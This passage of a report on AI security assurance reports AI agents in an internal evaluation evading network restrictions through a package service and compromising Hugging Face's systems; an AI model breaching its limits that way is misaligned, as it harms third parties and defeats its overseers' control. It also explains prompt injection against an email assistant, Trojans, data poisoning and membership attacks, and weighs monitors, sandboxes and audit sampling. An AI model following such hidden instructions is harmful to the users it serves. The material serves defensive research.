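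Now suppose the attacker has taken over a real customer's email account. The conversation is genuine and the customer is on the list of recipients. The attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to confirm a 40% discount, and the assistant confirms it. No unauthorised data has left the company, and every check has worked as designed. The attacker could also make the assistant give the manager a false summary of the email, which would not require the assistant to send anything. The remaining risk is that an attacker can misuse the authority the assistant needs for its job. The gateway can check who receives a message, but not whether the manager wanted to offer a discount. She might catch the discount if she had to approve every message, but people who approve dozens of messages a day tend to stop reading them.

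The company could tighten the restrictions further, but the assistant would be able to do less. If it could open only one conversation, it could not look up the price a customer paid last year. Another standard technique, information flow control, labels data by its source and restricts where it may go. A language model mixes everything it reads, so its output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. If the assistant has read a confidential price list, a rule against sending confidential material to customers would block every quotation.

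It is also unclear who should write the policy. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can choose its permissions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that with an agent there is only a user, who types a request and may know nothing about security. Researchers have proposed designs that contain prompt injection more tightly, but these also depend on someone correctly stating what the agent may do.

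### The cost of a separate field

Sinha and colleagues oppose separate institutions mainly because attackers do not care whether a weakness belongs to the AI or to the software around it. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI team attacked an AI component, but none of the AI red-team papers reported scanning the wider system or exploiting its ordinary software. The cyber teams overlooked the AI components.

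In the email example, an AI specialist would measure how often the model follows hidden instructions, and a network specialist would check that the login works properly. The damage depends on what a hijacked model can do with that login, and each specialist might leave this question to the other. Sinha and colleagues note that a system can be insecure even when each of its components is secure, and that the right controls can make a system secure despite insecure components.

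A separate field would also duplicate work. Cyber red teams already have mature tools and procedures for disclosing flaws, and rules of engagement that settle in advance what they may attack. Spring and Bawa warn that companies would waste time and money on parallel testing processes. Sinha and colleagues add that cyber red teaming has adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

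The review is limited evidence because it covers only what teams published, and they may do more in practice. Still, the argument for joint testing of deployed systems is strong. It applies less to research on the models themselves. The advice from CISA and its partners is for organisations that build, buy and run agents, and most of those organisations will never train a large model. DARPA has funded both kinds of work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, for example, was written by a team that included several DARPA-supported researchers.

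### Limiting harm without trusting the model

The obvious reply is that standard controls limit the damage without showing that the model is sound. Suppose that attackers send the email assistant 1,000 malicious messages in a year and the model follows 2% of them. Without controls, each of the 20 hijackings could expose all 40,000 messages in the mailbox. If the assistant can open only the current conversation, which might contain 10 messages, each hijacking can expose at most 1/4,000 as many. But there are still 20 hijackings, and the controls don't measure whether the true rate is 2% or 20%.

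*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) argues that AI risks differ in what it takes to establish that a vulnerability exists. A tester can show that a server lacks a password by connecting to it once, but showing that a model reliably gives in to a certain kind of manipulation takes many attempts. Smith and Ingram also find that traditional cybersecurity assessments often overlook risks specific to AI.

In the 2026 guidance, the agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would exclude handling a sales manager's mailbox. So the governments that most clearly reject a separate discipline also think that existing methods cannot yet justify much confidence in agents.

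Defenders of the ordinary view answer that engineers can assure a system even if its model is unsound. For example, the claim might be that no email goes to a new address without the manager's approval. An engineer can support that claim by examining the gateway and confirming that email cannot bypass the gateway. The claim, if true, holds even when the model carries a Trojan. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that engineers can tighten such a policy without undoing earlier protections, since removing permitted actions leaves every earlier prohibition in place. Retraining a model does not guarantee that earlier protections survive.

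That answer assumes the controls hold against the model itself, which may be difficult to ensure as models become more capable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, then compromised Hugging Face's systems. The researchers conclude that the engineers had not fully applied the established principles, because the package service could make outside requests for the agents and let supposedly isolated agents communicate.

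The diagnosis is plausible, but the principles are so broad that almost any breach can be described afterwards as violating one of them. The same researchers analysed eleven other attacks on agents and found a failure of information flow in every one. They acknowledge that tracking information through a language model is an unsolved problem, so their claim that the principles would have prevented these attacks depends partly on methods that don't exist yet.

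The answer is weakest for systems whose purpose is to use the model's judgement. A reference monitor can block an email to a stranger, but it can't detect that a car's sign reader has misclassified a stop sign as a speed limit sign without another source of information about the sign. Engineers can supply one, such as a map of known signs, but if a temporary stop sign is not on the map, the car's safety again depends on the model.

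## The case for proving security in the design

When a car's safety depends on its sign reader, assuring that safety requires evidence about the sign reader itself. Tests give evidence only about the inputs tried, and patching begins only after someone finds a flaw. Supporters of a third view conclude that neither can justify high confidence. They want engineers to state precisely what a system must always or never do, then prove that the design complies for every input the statement covers. The techniques for doing this are called formal methods.

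A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet. If engineers prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, any attack that needs such a write will fail. But the proof covers only the property they stated, and it holds only under their assumptions.

### Provably secure aircraft software

The best evidence for this view comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that DARPA began in 2012 to protect vehicle software. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues on one of the HACMS teams, describes the usual response to security flaws as "patch and pray". The team worked on a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Before the work started, professional attackers hijacked the quadcopter's unencrypted radio link and broke into the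 helicopter's software within an hour.

The engineers began with requirements in plain language, for example that the aircraft executes only well-formed commands from its ground station. They then modelled the software as components and specified which components may exchange data. Each component had a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. A program tried to prove the requirements for the whole aircraft from these contracts. When it could not, it produced a scenario in which a requirement failed, which the engineers could use to correct the design.

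The engineers wrote the critical components in Ivory, a language that excludes many of the memory errors common in C. The computer that communicated with the ground ran the seL4 microkernel, whose proofs show that components can communicate only through permitted channels. Another tool generated the final software from the model, so that it would match the design they had analysed.

Some of the software remained unproven. The helicopter's flight control computer kept a commercial operating system because of its hardware, and most of the tool that assembled the final software had no proof either. The camera software ran on ordinary Linux in a sealed-off partition. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher compares this approach to strengthening an old building against earthquakes, since engineers can protect an existing system without rebuilding all of it. They still had to rewrite about 80,000 of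 the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

The attackers tried again after each of the programme's three phases. They had the source code, had attended design meetings, and had six weeks to attack the helicopter. They found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts. DARPA then gave them access to the camera partition, and they could not break out of it, even during a flight with two test pilots on board.

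This is a strong result, because the attackers knew the design and had easily defeated the original software. Darren Cofer's paper claims provable security against many classes of attack, but he went further when he told reporters that the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", as quoted in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). The paper's requirements allow an authorised user to issue any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, so an attacker who takes over that user's identity can do the same. Proofs about software also cannot stop an enemy from jamming the radio, so the team could only specify what the aircraft should do when it loses contact.

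HACMS also did not prove anything about a learned model. On the quadcopter, the engineers isolated the parts they did not trust, including the software that picked out objects of a given colour in camera images. The programme therefore shows how well proof can protect the software around a model, which supports the previous section's case for containment as much as it does the third view.

Kathleen Fisher created HACMS while she was a DARPA programme manager (2011 to 2014), according to the Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher, PhD*. She headed the agency's Information Innovation Office from May 2022 to September 2025, then established a centre at RAND that applies AI and formal methods to cybersecurity. In February 2026 she became chief executive of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*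 (2025) describes as based on DARPA. At the National Academies meeting that April, she spoke on the convergence of AI, cyber and formal methods.

### A guarantee for a learned classifier

Randomised smoothing, a form of certified robustness, offers a limited proof about a trained model. It guarantees that small changes to an input will not alter the model's answer. Others had proposed the method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how large those changes can be in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

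The method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs an existing classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. An attacker who changes the image slightly also shifts the noisy copies, but their distribution stays much the same, so the share of copies that get each answer can change only a little.

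The guarantee holds for any change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $R$ is the certified radius and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label is $p_A$, and $p_B$ is the same probability for the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. By symmetry, $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

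Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "stop sign" and 10% "speed limit". Then

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\left(1.28 - (-1.28)\right) \approx 0.64$$

and no change smaller than 0.64 can make the smoothed classifier answer "speed limit". In the worst case, a change of size 0.3 reduces the share of votes for "stop sign" from 90% to 75%. At 0.64 the share could fall to 50%, where the vote is tied.

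In the earlier example, an attacker fooled a linear classifier by changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02. That change has size 2.0, about three times this radius. Certifying a radius of 2.0 with the same noise would require around 100,000 noisy copies, and the classifier would have to give them all the same label.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly for a neural network, so the computer estimates them from a sample, using a cautiously low figure for $p_A$ and a cautiously high one for $p_B$. The sample may still be misleading, but Cohen and colleagues set the chance of this at 0.1% or less per image.

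They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The smoothed classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, and at a radius of 3.0 for 12%. Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at the first setting to 44% at the second. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, which is too slow for a car reading road signs, but classifying it without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds.

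### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that an answer will stay the same, but the answer may be wrong. If an attacker has already altered a stop sign so that the model reads it as "speed limit", that wrong answer can be certified. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same label with a probability of 0.75. It can certify every image, even though most of its answers are wrong.

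Many attacks are also outside the guarantee. Rotating a picture slightly can change many pixels by a large amount. If a sticky note covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each by 0.5, the size of the change is 5, far beyond the radii above. A certificate of this kind therefore gives little protection against a Trojan with such a trigger. It also does not affect whether someone can copy the model by querying it.

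Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates may offer more "security theater" than security, especially if a company drops other protections because it believes its model is guaranteed to be secure. They add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search. Their main criticism applies to new inputs, for which nobody knows the right answer. But when developers test a model on labelled images, certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so it is sound evidence about those images and changes of the certified size.

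### Certifying larger models in 2025 and 2026

According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), most methods that analyse a network's internal structure work only on models much smaller than those in use. Smoothing scales better because it needs only the model's answers, and the paper extends it from classifiers to models that generate text about images. Researchers have also made smoothing more accurate by using a second model to remove much of the noise from each noisy copy of the input before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) refines this technique and reports record certified accuracy on ImageNet.

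Another method limits how quickly a model's score can change. If a change of size $d$ moves the score by at most $K \times d$, then a score of size $s$ cannot change sign until the change reaches $s/K$. For the linear classifier, $K$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

$$K = \sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$$

The picture scored 1.0, so no change smaller than 1.0 could flip the answer. The attack had size 2.0, and it succeeded.

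Deep networks usually have a $K$ too large, or too hard to calculate accurately, for this to be useful. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) therefore built a network from layers that each have a $K$ of at most 1, so the whole network does too. The guarantee is certain and needs no vote. They applied the method to image models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier models of this type had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, they report up to 8% higher certified accuracy than the earlier models at a radius of 1.

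That is a large advance in scale, but the design leaves out attention, the mechanism that transformer models use to relate different parts of their input. Attention has no comparably simple limit on $K$, and most leading language models depend on it. Smoothing avoids this problem, but running a large language model many times for each answer takes a lot of computation. *CluCERT* (2025), which proposes a version that needs less computation, notes that few researchers have applied the method to text. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) also says that the repeated runs may be impractical for large networks, and that the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, not the original.

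Certificates for text typically cover only a limited number of altered words. A prompt injection can add whole paragraphs, so such a certificate would not show that an email assistant is safe from a malicious email.

### Proof combined with monitoring and measurement

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017 and has since ended, dealt with vehicles that contain learned components. It combined design-stage proofs with monitors that check during operation whether the assumptions behind the proofs still hold. Researchers applied this approach to a neural network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centre line.

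For example, suppose the aircraft drifts sideways at no more than 1 metre per second. A monitor with its own position sensor detects an error within 1 second, and the brakes stop the aircraft within another 4 seconds. The aircraft can then drift at most 5 metres. If the runway's edge is 8 metres away, an engineer can prove that the aircraft stays on the runway without proving anything about the network. The proof no longer applies if an attacker also fools the monitor's sensor, or if stopping is dangerous, as it would be in flight.

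DARPA announced AI Quantified in 2024 to seek mathematical guarantees about what a model can do. Ordinary statistics already provide some. If a model solves 1,000 randomly chosen problems without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of problems drawn in the same way. The programme aims for theory that would extend such guarantees to whole classes of problems. That would make test scores much more informative about average performance, but not about the worst case.

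### Building logic into learning

Two other DARPA programmes combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit rules. ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), announced in 2022, develops these hybrid systems for tasks like surveillance by autonomous drones. A network might identify a vehicle and a building, and the system would then decide where the drone should fly next by applying rules that people can read and check.

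CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), announced in February 2026, is meant to integrate learning and reasoning more tightly. Its programme manager, Grosof (2026), defines assurance as verifiability combined with strong explainability, obtained through automated logical proofs. Under this definition, each answer should come with a proof that a person can follow.

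DARPA argues in *CLARA* (2026) that companies "tack" reasoning components onto a language model and get only weak assurance. Its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) explains that in such designs the learned model often sends requests to an external reasoning system. DARPA wants CLARA to make logic part of how the model learns and reaches its answers. This criticism of current designs is fair when the model controls whether the rules are consulted, but it has less force against a reference monitor, which checks every action whether or not the model requests a check.

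Grosof cites DeepProbLog, an existing system that trains neural networks and logical rules together. Suppose a system of this kind has to add two handwritten digits. The network gives the first digit a 90% chance of being 3 and a 10% chance of being 8. It gives the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 6. The system then uses the rules of addition to calculate a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% that the sum is 8. In training, it can learn from the correct sum alone, because the rules link an error in the sum to the network's reading of each digit.

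A person can check that 3 and 5 add up to 8, but no proof establishes that the first picture shows a 3. If an attacker alters the picture so that the network reads it as an 8, the system will derive 13 by equally valid steps. Being able to check the reasoning should help investigators find out what went wrong, but it does not stop an attacker from fooling the network.

The calculations must also remain manageable. Grosof gives the example of 600 statements that may each be true or false. A system would need 2<sup>600</sup> probabilities, a number with more than 180 digits, to describe every combination. If the statements form 60 independent groups of 10, it needs only 60 × 2<sup>10</sup>, or 61,440. But if the system treats groups as independent when they are not, its answers may be wrong, and DARPA expects learning the right structure to be one of the programme's technical challenges.

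CLARA's ambitious targets require teams to make their systems fully verifiable without a higher error rate than the best existing systems. In March, DARPA (2026) moved the planned start to 22 June 2026. On that timetable, the 15-month first phase would end in September 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the approach works.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024, before Fisher arrived. Its plan has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. The specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the AI's proposed action will meet the specification according to the world model. A powerful AI may help produce the action and the proof, but nobody has to trust it, because checking a proof is much simpler than finding one.

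For Britain's electricity grid, which runs at 50 hertz, the specification might, for example, require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The world model would describe how power stations, batteries and demand affect the frequency. An AI system could propose a battery schedule with a proof that the frequency stays within those limits, and the operator would use the schedule only if the verifier accepted the proof.

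This is the most complete of the designs because it includes the effects of an action on the world, but it depends on the world model being right. If an attacker switches off thousands of household heaters at once and the model does not allow for that, the grid may fail even if the proof is flawless.

### Who can write the specification?

All of these methods need somebody to state what should be true, and nobody knows how to do that for open-ended tasks. Even for a stop sign, smoothing avoids the problem by comparing the model's answer only with its answers to nearby images, so it cannot show that the answer is right. An office assistant might be required never to mislead the manager in its summaries, but no one has a formal definition of "mislead" that a verifier could check.

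One of Grosof's examples is a targeting system with a rule against striking too close to a school bus. A CLARA applicant asked DARPA how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before a school bus may be within an attack target. DARPA replied that the systems should provide probabilities and information about them, such as upper and lower bounds. That information is useful to whoever makes the decision, but it does not answer the applicant's question, because people still have to choose the threshold that the logic will apply consistently.

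Supporters of proof can reply that much critical work requires proving only narrow properties. HACMS proved that an aircraft rejects unauthorised commands without having to define a good flight. In other fields, the rules are already written down. Grosof describes a pilot project, based on his own earlier work, that checked banks' compliance with a Federal Reserve regulation. He estimates that it was about 1,000 times faster than the largely manual process of the time and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. In the military, testing a typical software upgrade on older weapons can take 12 to 18 months, which is partly why the US Air Force has chosen its MQ-9 Reaper drone for a trial of DARPA's software tools.

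The reply is convincing for properties that concern messages, memory or physical quantities such as distance and frequency, but much weaker for those that depend on what an image shows or a sentence means. The email assistant needs both kinds of property. Its designers can prove that it follows a rule about recipients, but not that its summaries are accurate.

The HACMS engineers drew the narrow properties they proved partly from public catalogues of known attacks and weaknesses. Their proofs cover every way of violating those properties, including ways that nobody has discovered, but an attacker may look for a harmful action that no property forbids. That is a good reason to have a red team attack the system after the engineers have proved it secure, as HACMS did.

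## The government programmes: what they pay for and who uses the results

In HACMS, DARPA paid both the engineers who rebuilt the helicopter's software and the attackers who tried to break into it. Most DARPA and IARPA programmes separate building from testing in this way. This is especially useful for AI assurance, where confidence in a system depends on how hard somebody has looked for failures.

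### How a programme runs

Each programme has a manager, usually a specialist who joins the agency for three to five years. Fisher started HACMS during one of these terms. The manager picks a question that is still open and persuades the agency to fund an attempt to answer it.

The agency then looks for research teams. It often holds a Proposers' Day, where managers present their plans to possible applicants, as IARPA did for TrojAI and SAILS on 26 February 2019. MeriTalk's *IARPA sets Proposers’ Day session for two AI related programs* explains that this normally comes before a broad agency announcement, a public call for proposals. The call describes the problem and leaves the method to the applicants. IARPA had already posted a version of the SAILS call on 11 December 2018 and asked for feedback by the end of January, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS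 program*.

Several teams usually work on the same question with different methods. The agency divides the work into phases with targets, and can stop paying a team that misses them. Programmes also have an end date. IARPA's *ReSCIND BAA*, the call for proposals for a programme on the psychology of human hackers, set a planned length of 45 months, from about November 2023 to August 2027.

A separate team measures the results. For TrojAI, NIST ran a challenge open to anyone who could build a Trojan detector, evaluated the entries after each round and shared the results with IARPA (Executive Gov, *NIST IARPA host challenge to detect Trojan attacks against AI systems*, 2023). An outside evaluator can use triggers the performers have never seen, whereas performers who choose their own test models tend to choose the kinds of Trojan they designed their detector to find.

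This way of working suits questions with a measurable answer, such as whether a detector can tell tampered models from clean ones. It is less suited to ongoing work, such as maintaining software and keeping tests up to date, which somebody else has to take over when the programme ends and its manager and performers move on.

### What each programme bets on

The table lists the main research programmes and the view of AI assurance that each mostly relies on. "Own methods" means the programme looks for techniques that cybersecurity does not have. The classification is a judgement, since few programmes rely on only one view.

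| Programme | Funder | Start and status | Question | Main bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | DARPA | 2012; ended | Can engineers prove that vehicle software is secure? | Proof |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | 2017; ended | Can a vehicle with learned parts stay within proven limits? | Proof, with monitoring |
| SAILS | IARPA | Draft call in December 2018 | Can a model under attack keep its training data private? | Own methods |
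| GARD | DARPA | 2019; ended | Which defences work against broad classes of attack? | Own methods |
| TrojAI | IARPA | 2019; final report in 2026 | Does a finished model contain a Trojan? | Own methods |
| ANSR | DARPA | Announced in 2022 | Can networks and explicit rules work together reliably? | Proof |
| AI Quantified | DARPA | Announced in 2024 | What can mathematics guarantee about a model's abilities? | Proof |
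| Safeguarded AI | ARIA (UK) | 2024 | Can an AI system prove that its proposed actions are safe? | Proof |
| SABER | DARPA | Official notice in March 2025 | How vulnerable are military AI systems in the field? | Own methods, within red teaming |
| CLARA | DARPA | Planned start in June 2026; first phase to September 2027 | Can a system learn and also prove its conclusions? | Proof |
| AI Forge | DARPA and the National Science Foundation | 2026; second set of challenges published | Can operators understand, control and defend advanced AI? | All three views |

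DARPA funded GARD to find defences for learned models, and also paid for designs that would depend less on such defences. In its notice for SABER, reproduced by SAM Daily (2025), DARPA wrote that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", because researchers had tested attacks mostly under well-controlled conditions.

No programme in the table mainly funds ordinary security engineering. This would be expected even if the ordinary view is right. If organisations already know how to protect AI systems but have failed to do it, they need trained staff, better purchasing rules and enforcement more than research. Counting research programmes therefore can't show which view is correct.

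### SAILS and the privacy of training data

SAILS dealt with attackers who want to learn about a model's training data. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) lists three attacks that concerned IARPA, including one that reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, as with the recovered faces, and one that reveals statistics about the whole data set. If an agency trains a model on satellite images, an attacker who learns that a third of them show the same port also learns that the agency is watching that port.

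The third is a membership query, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. It can work because a model is often more confident about examples it was trained on. Suppose that a face recognition model gives a confidence above 99% for 80% of the photographs in its training set, but for only 20% of other photographs. An attacker has a photograph of a suspected informant and thinks it equally likely that the photograph was or was not in the set. Without breaking into any system, the attacker submits the photograph to the model, which returns a confidence of 99.5%. A confidence above 99% is four times as likely for a training photograph, so the attacker can now be 80% sure that the photograph was in the set.

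IARPA wanted models that would not reveal sensitive information under such attacks. According to MeriTalk, the agency also hoped to establish a "science of security" for these weaknesses in fields including speech and images.

The best-known guarantee against membership queries is older than SAILS. Differential privacy, a definition from 2006, requires that adding or removing one record hardly changes what a training procedure is likely to produce. A procedure $M$ satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if

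$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise during training.

When $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If a model trained without the informant's photograph has a 20% chance of giving it a confidence above 99%, a model trained with it has at most about a 22% chance. An attacker who began at even odds can then be at most 52.5% sure that the photograph was used in training. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit rises to 73%, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ to 99.97%, which is practically no protection. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ require more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

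This is a proof about a learned model, and unlike randomised smoothing, it holds whatever input the attacker sends. But it protects only individual records. It does not hide the fact that a third of the images show the same port, since removing one image leaves that fact unchanged. SAILS therefore covered problems that the available proof only partly solved.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is the broadest of the programmes. The White House asked for it in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, and DARPA developed it with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in June, sets out the first 15 research challenges. Eight leading AI companies and officials from over 15 defence and intelligence agencies had agreed on these challenges at a workshop in January.

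AI Forge runs differently from a classic DARPA programme. According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, each university may submit one proposal of up to five pages on one challenge. Riverside Research, a nonprofit that administers the forum, passes the proposals to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. The winners get 12 months for their projects. In the first cycle, each project could cost at most $1.5 million including overheads, with computing paid for separately. The $1.5 million would pay for six researchers for a year if each cost $250,000 with overheads.

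Universities were keen on AI Forge, and DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information. The first cycle had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the website still listed no active projects or published results, so the research cannot be judged yet.

The challenges fall under three headings. Interpretability means making a model's behaviour understandable to people, which addresses the opacity that makes trained models so hard to repair. DARPA criticises many current methods for finding only correlations. Such a method might link a yellow patch to a model's misreading of a stop sign. DARPA wants causal claims that an operator can test, for example by changing one internal signal and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Another challenge concerns agents that fail only after many steps, when the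 cause may have occurred much earlier and the investigator cannot see inside the model.

Control means getting a system to reliably do what its operators intend. The programme draws on views that its supporters usually present as rivals. DARPA asks for "provably secure-by-construction" sandboxes, which are closed environments for running an agent. It assumes that the agent may not be trustworthy, which is also the assumption behind a reference monitor. It also asks for signed records of where every component came from, which is standard practice in software. But it considers external wrappers insufficient for models that misunderstand what people want, and it wants models that recognise their own uncertainty and stop to ask.

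DARPA acknowledges that containment could slow an agent too much if every action is checked before it happens. It suggests checking only high-stakes actions in advance and auditing samples of the rest. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 low-stakes actions a day and the auditors check 1% of them. If an attacker causes 10 harmful actions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is only about 10%. If the attacker causes 300, it is about 95%. Sampling can reveal a campaign but is unlikely to catch a single theft, so the protection depends on correctly identifying which actions are high-stakes.

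The third heading, adversarial robustness, is closest to GARD and TrojAI. DARPA asks for methods that limit how much damage bad data can do, because it does not expect anyone to guarantee the integrity of data from the internet. One existing method is to split the data into many slices, for example 101, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. A poisoned photograph can affect only the model trained on its slice. If 70 models vote "stop sign" and 31 vote "speed limit", an attacker has to corrupt at least 20 slices to change the result. But each model learns from only about 1% of the data, so the method is hard to apply to a large language model.

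Some of the challenges contain policy choices, such as whether to let systems keep learning after deployment. Continued learning lets an attacker poison a system slowly, as spammers tried to do with Gmail's filter. DARPA states that the military benefits of such systems outweigh the risks and asks researchers to solve the security problems. A security engineer might reasonably answer that some systems should not learn in the field until researchers have solved those problems.

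The programme is also weaker than TrojAI in one respect that matters for assurance, because the steps that GovSignals lists include no separate evaluation team. They end with a demonstration to the Governing Council, the body that selected the project. A 12-month project might produce a clever defence, but demonstrating it to the project's sponsors is no substitute for having people try to break it with adaptive attacks.

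By late November 2026, GovSignals had posted nine challenges for the second cycle under four headings, of which "AI Assurance" was new. The topics under it include how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. Much of this heading is rearranged from the first report, which included the evaluation of scientific results under interpretability and evidence for deployment under control. Still, DARPA now treats assurance as a research subject in its own right, and as work that continues after a system enters service. Adversarial robustness has its own heading, so this use of "assurance" is wider than security.

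### Language models, and programmes outside DARPA

TrojAI began before large language models were widespread. As it was ending, Rick Muller, then IARPA's director, said these models would be a major focus of the agency's next AI security programme (Doubleday, *IARPA looks to next round of AI cybersecurity research*). One concern was that a chatbot might leak secrets.

IARPA has also studied language models in its BENGAL programme (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), which looks for ways to detect and measure faults such as inventing facts or passing sensitive information to someone who should not have it. These faults can occur without an attacker, so BENGAL is partly about safety.

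The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, announced an AI Security Center in September 2023. The centre mainly works with companies and publishes advice, including on how to deploy a model that someone else built. Much of that advice is ordinary security engineering, such as restricting access to the weights and checking files before use. The advice is closer to CISA's position than to DARPA's, and organisations can act on it immediately.

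Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with an initial £8.22 million of government money. The laboratory brings the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre together with universities and the Alan Turing Institute. Germany's federal Cyberagentur funds high-risk security research in a way that resembles DARPA's. Its projects include HEGEMON, a competition on how to evaluate large generative models for security work. The European Union's research budget has supported ELSA, a network of universities, institutes and companies working on secure and safe AI. Such a network builds up a research community, whereas DARPA pays teams to reach a target by a deadline.

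### IARPA turns to buying prototypes

IARPA changed its approach in April 2026, when it announced five AI programmes that it would run through prototype agreements, a flexible kind of contract intended to attract companies that don't normally work for the government. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes the programmes, none of which is about the security of AI. They cover circuit design, satellite imagery, coded language, locating videos by sound, and assessing neurological conditions from video.

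On 31 July the agency launched its Solutions Marketplace. Aaron Lukas, the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence, said in the announcement that he wants to "push beyond conventional research and development models" and get technology faster and at lower cost (IARPA, 2026). A company, university or individual submits a form, a video of at most five minutes and five slides. Under the rules, experts are to assess submissions within about 30 days of the end of each month (IARPA, 2026). Intelligence agencies can then buy anything rated "awardable" without holding another competition. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) points out that one submission can lead to contracts with several agencies.

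One of the marketplace's five focus areas is "Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Security". It includes detecting poisoned data, defending against evasion while a model is running, protecting weights from theft, "provable containment", red teaming, and software that writes and mathematically verifies patches. The list covers all three views and mixes securing AI with using AI for cyber defence.

The marketplace can also pay for research, but each seller chooses the problem, describes its own solution and names a price. In TrojAI, by contrast, every team worked on the same problem and NIST compared their solutions on the same models. Two marketplace sellers might both claim to detect 95% of Trojans, one on small image classifiers and the other on language models, each using triggers it chose itself. Experts can judge from a video and slides whether the claims are plausible, but they can't measure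 the detection rates. An agency could pay for an independent test later, but it would have to arrange the test itself.

This is probably a better way to spend money than a four-year programme when the product already has other customers. An agency can buy a scanner that checks model files for malicious commands, but detecting Trojans in a large language model is still a research problem, and nobody has a solution to sell. Neither the five programmes nor the marketplace is the next research programme that Muller described. IARPA is still involved in the field, since it is listed as a sponsor of AI Forge, but its new approach has no obvious place for the shared tests that made TrojAI valuable.

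### The White House task force and CISA's absence

Political attention rose sharply after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

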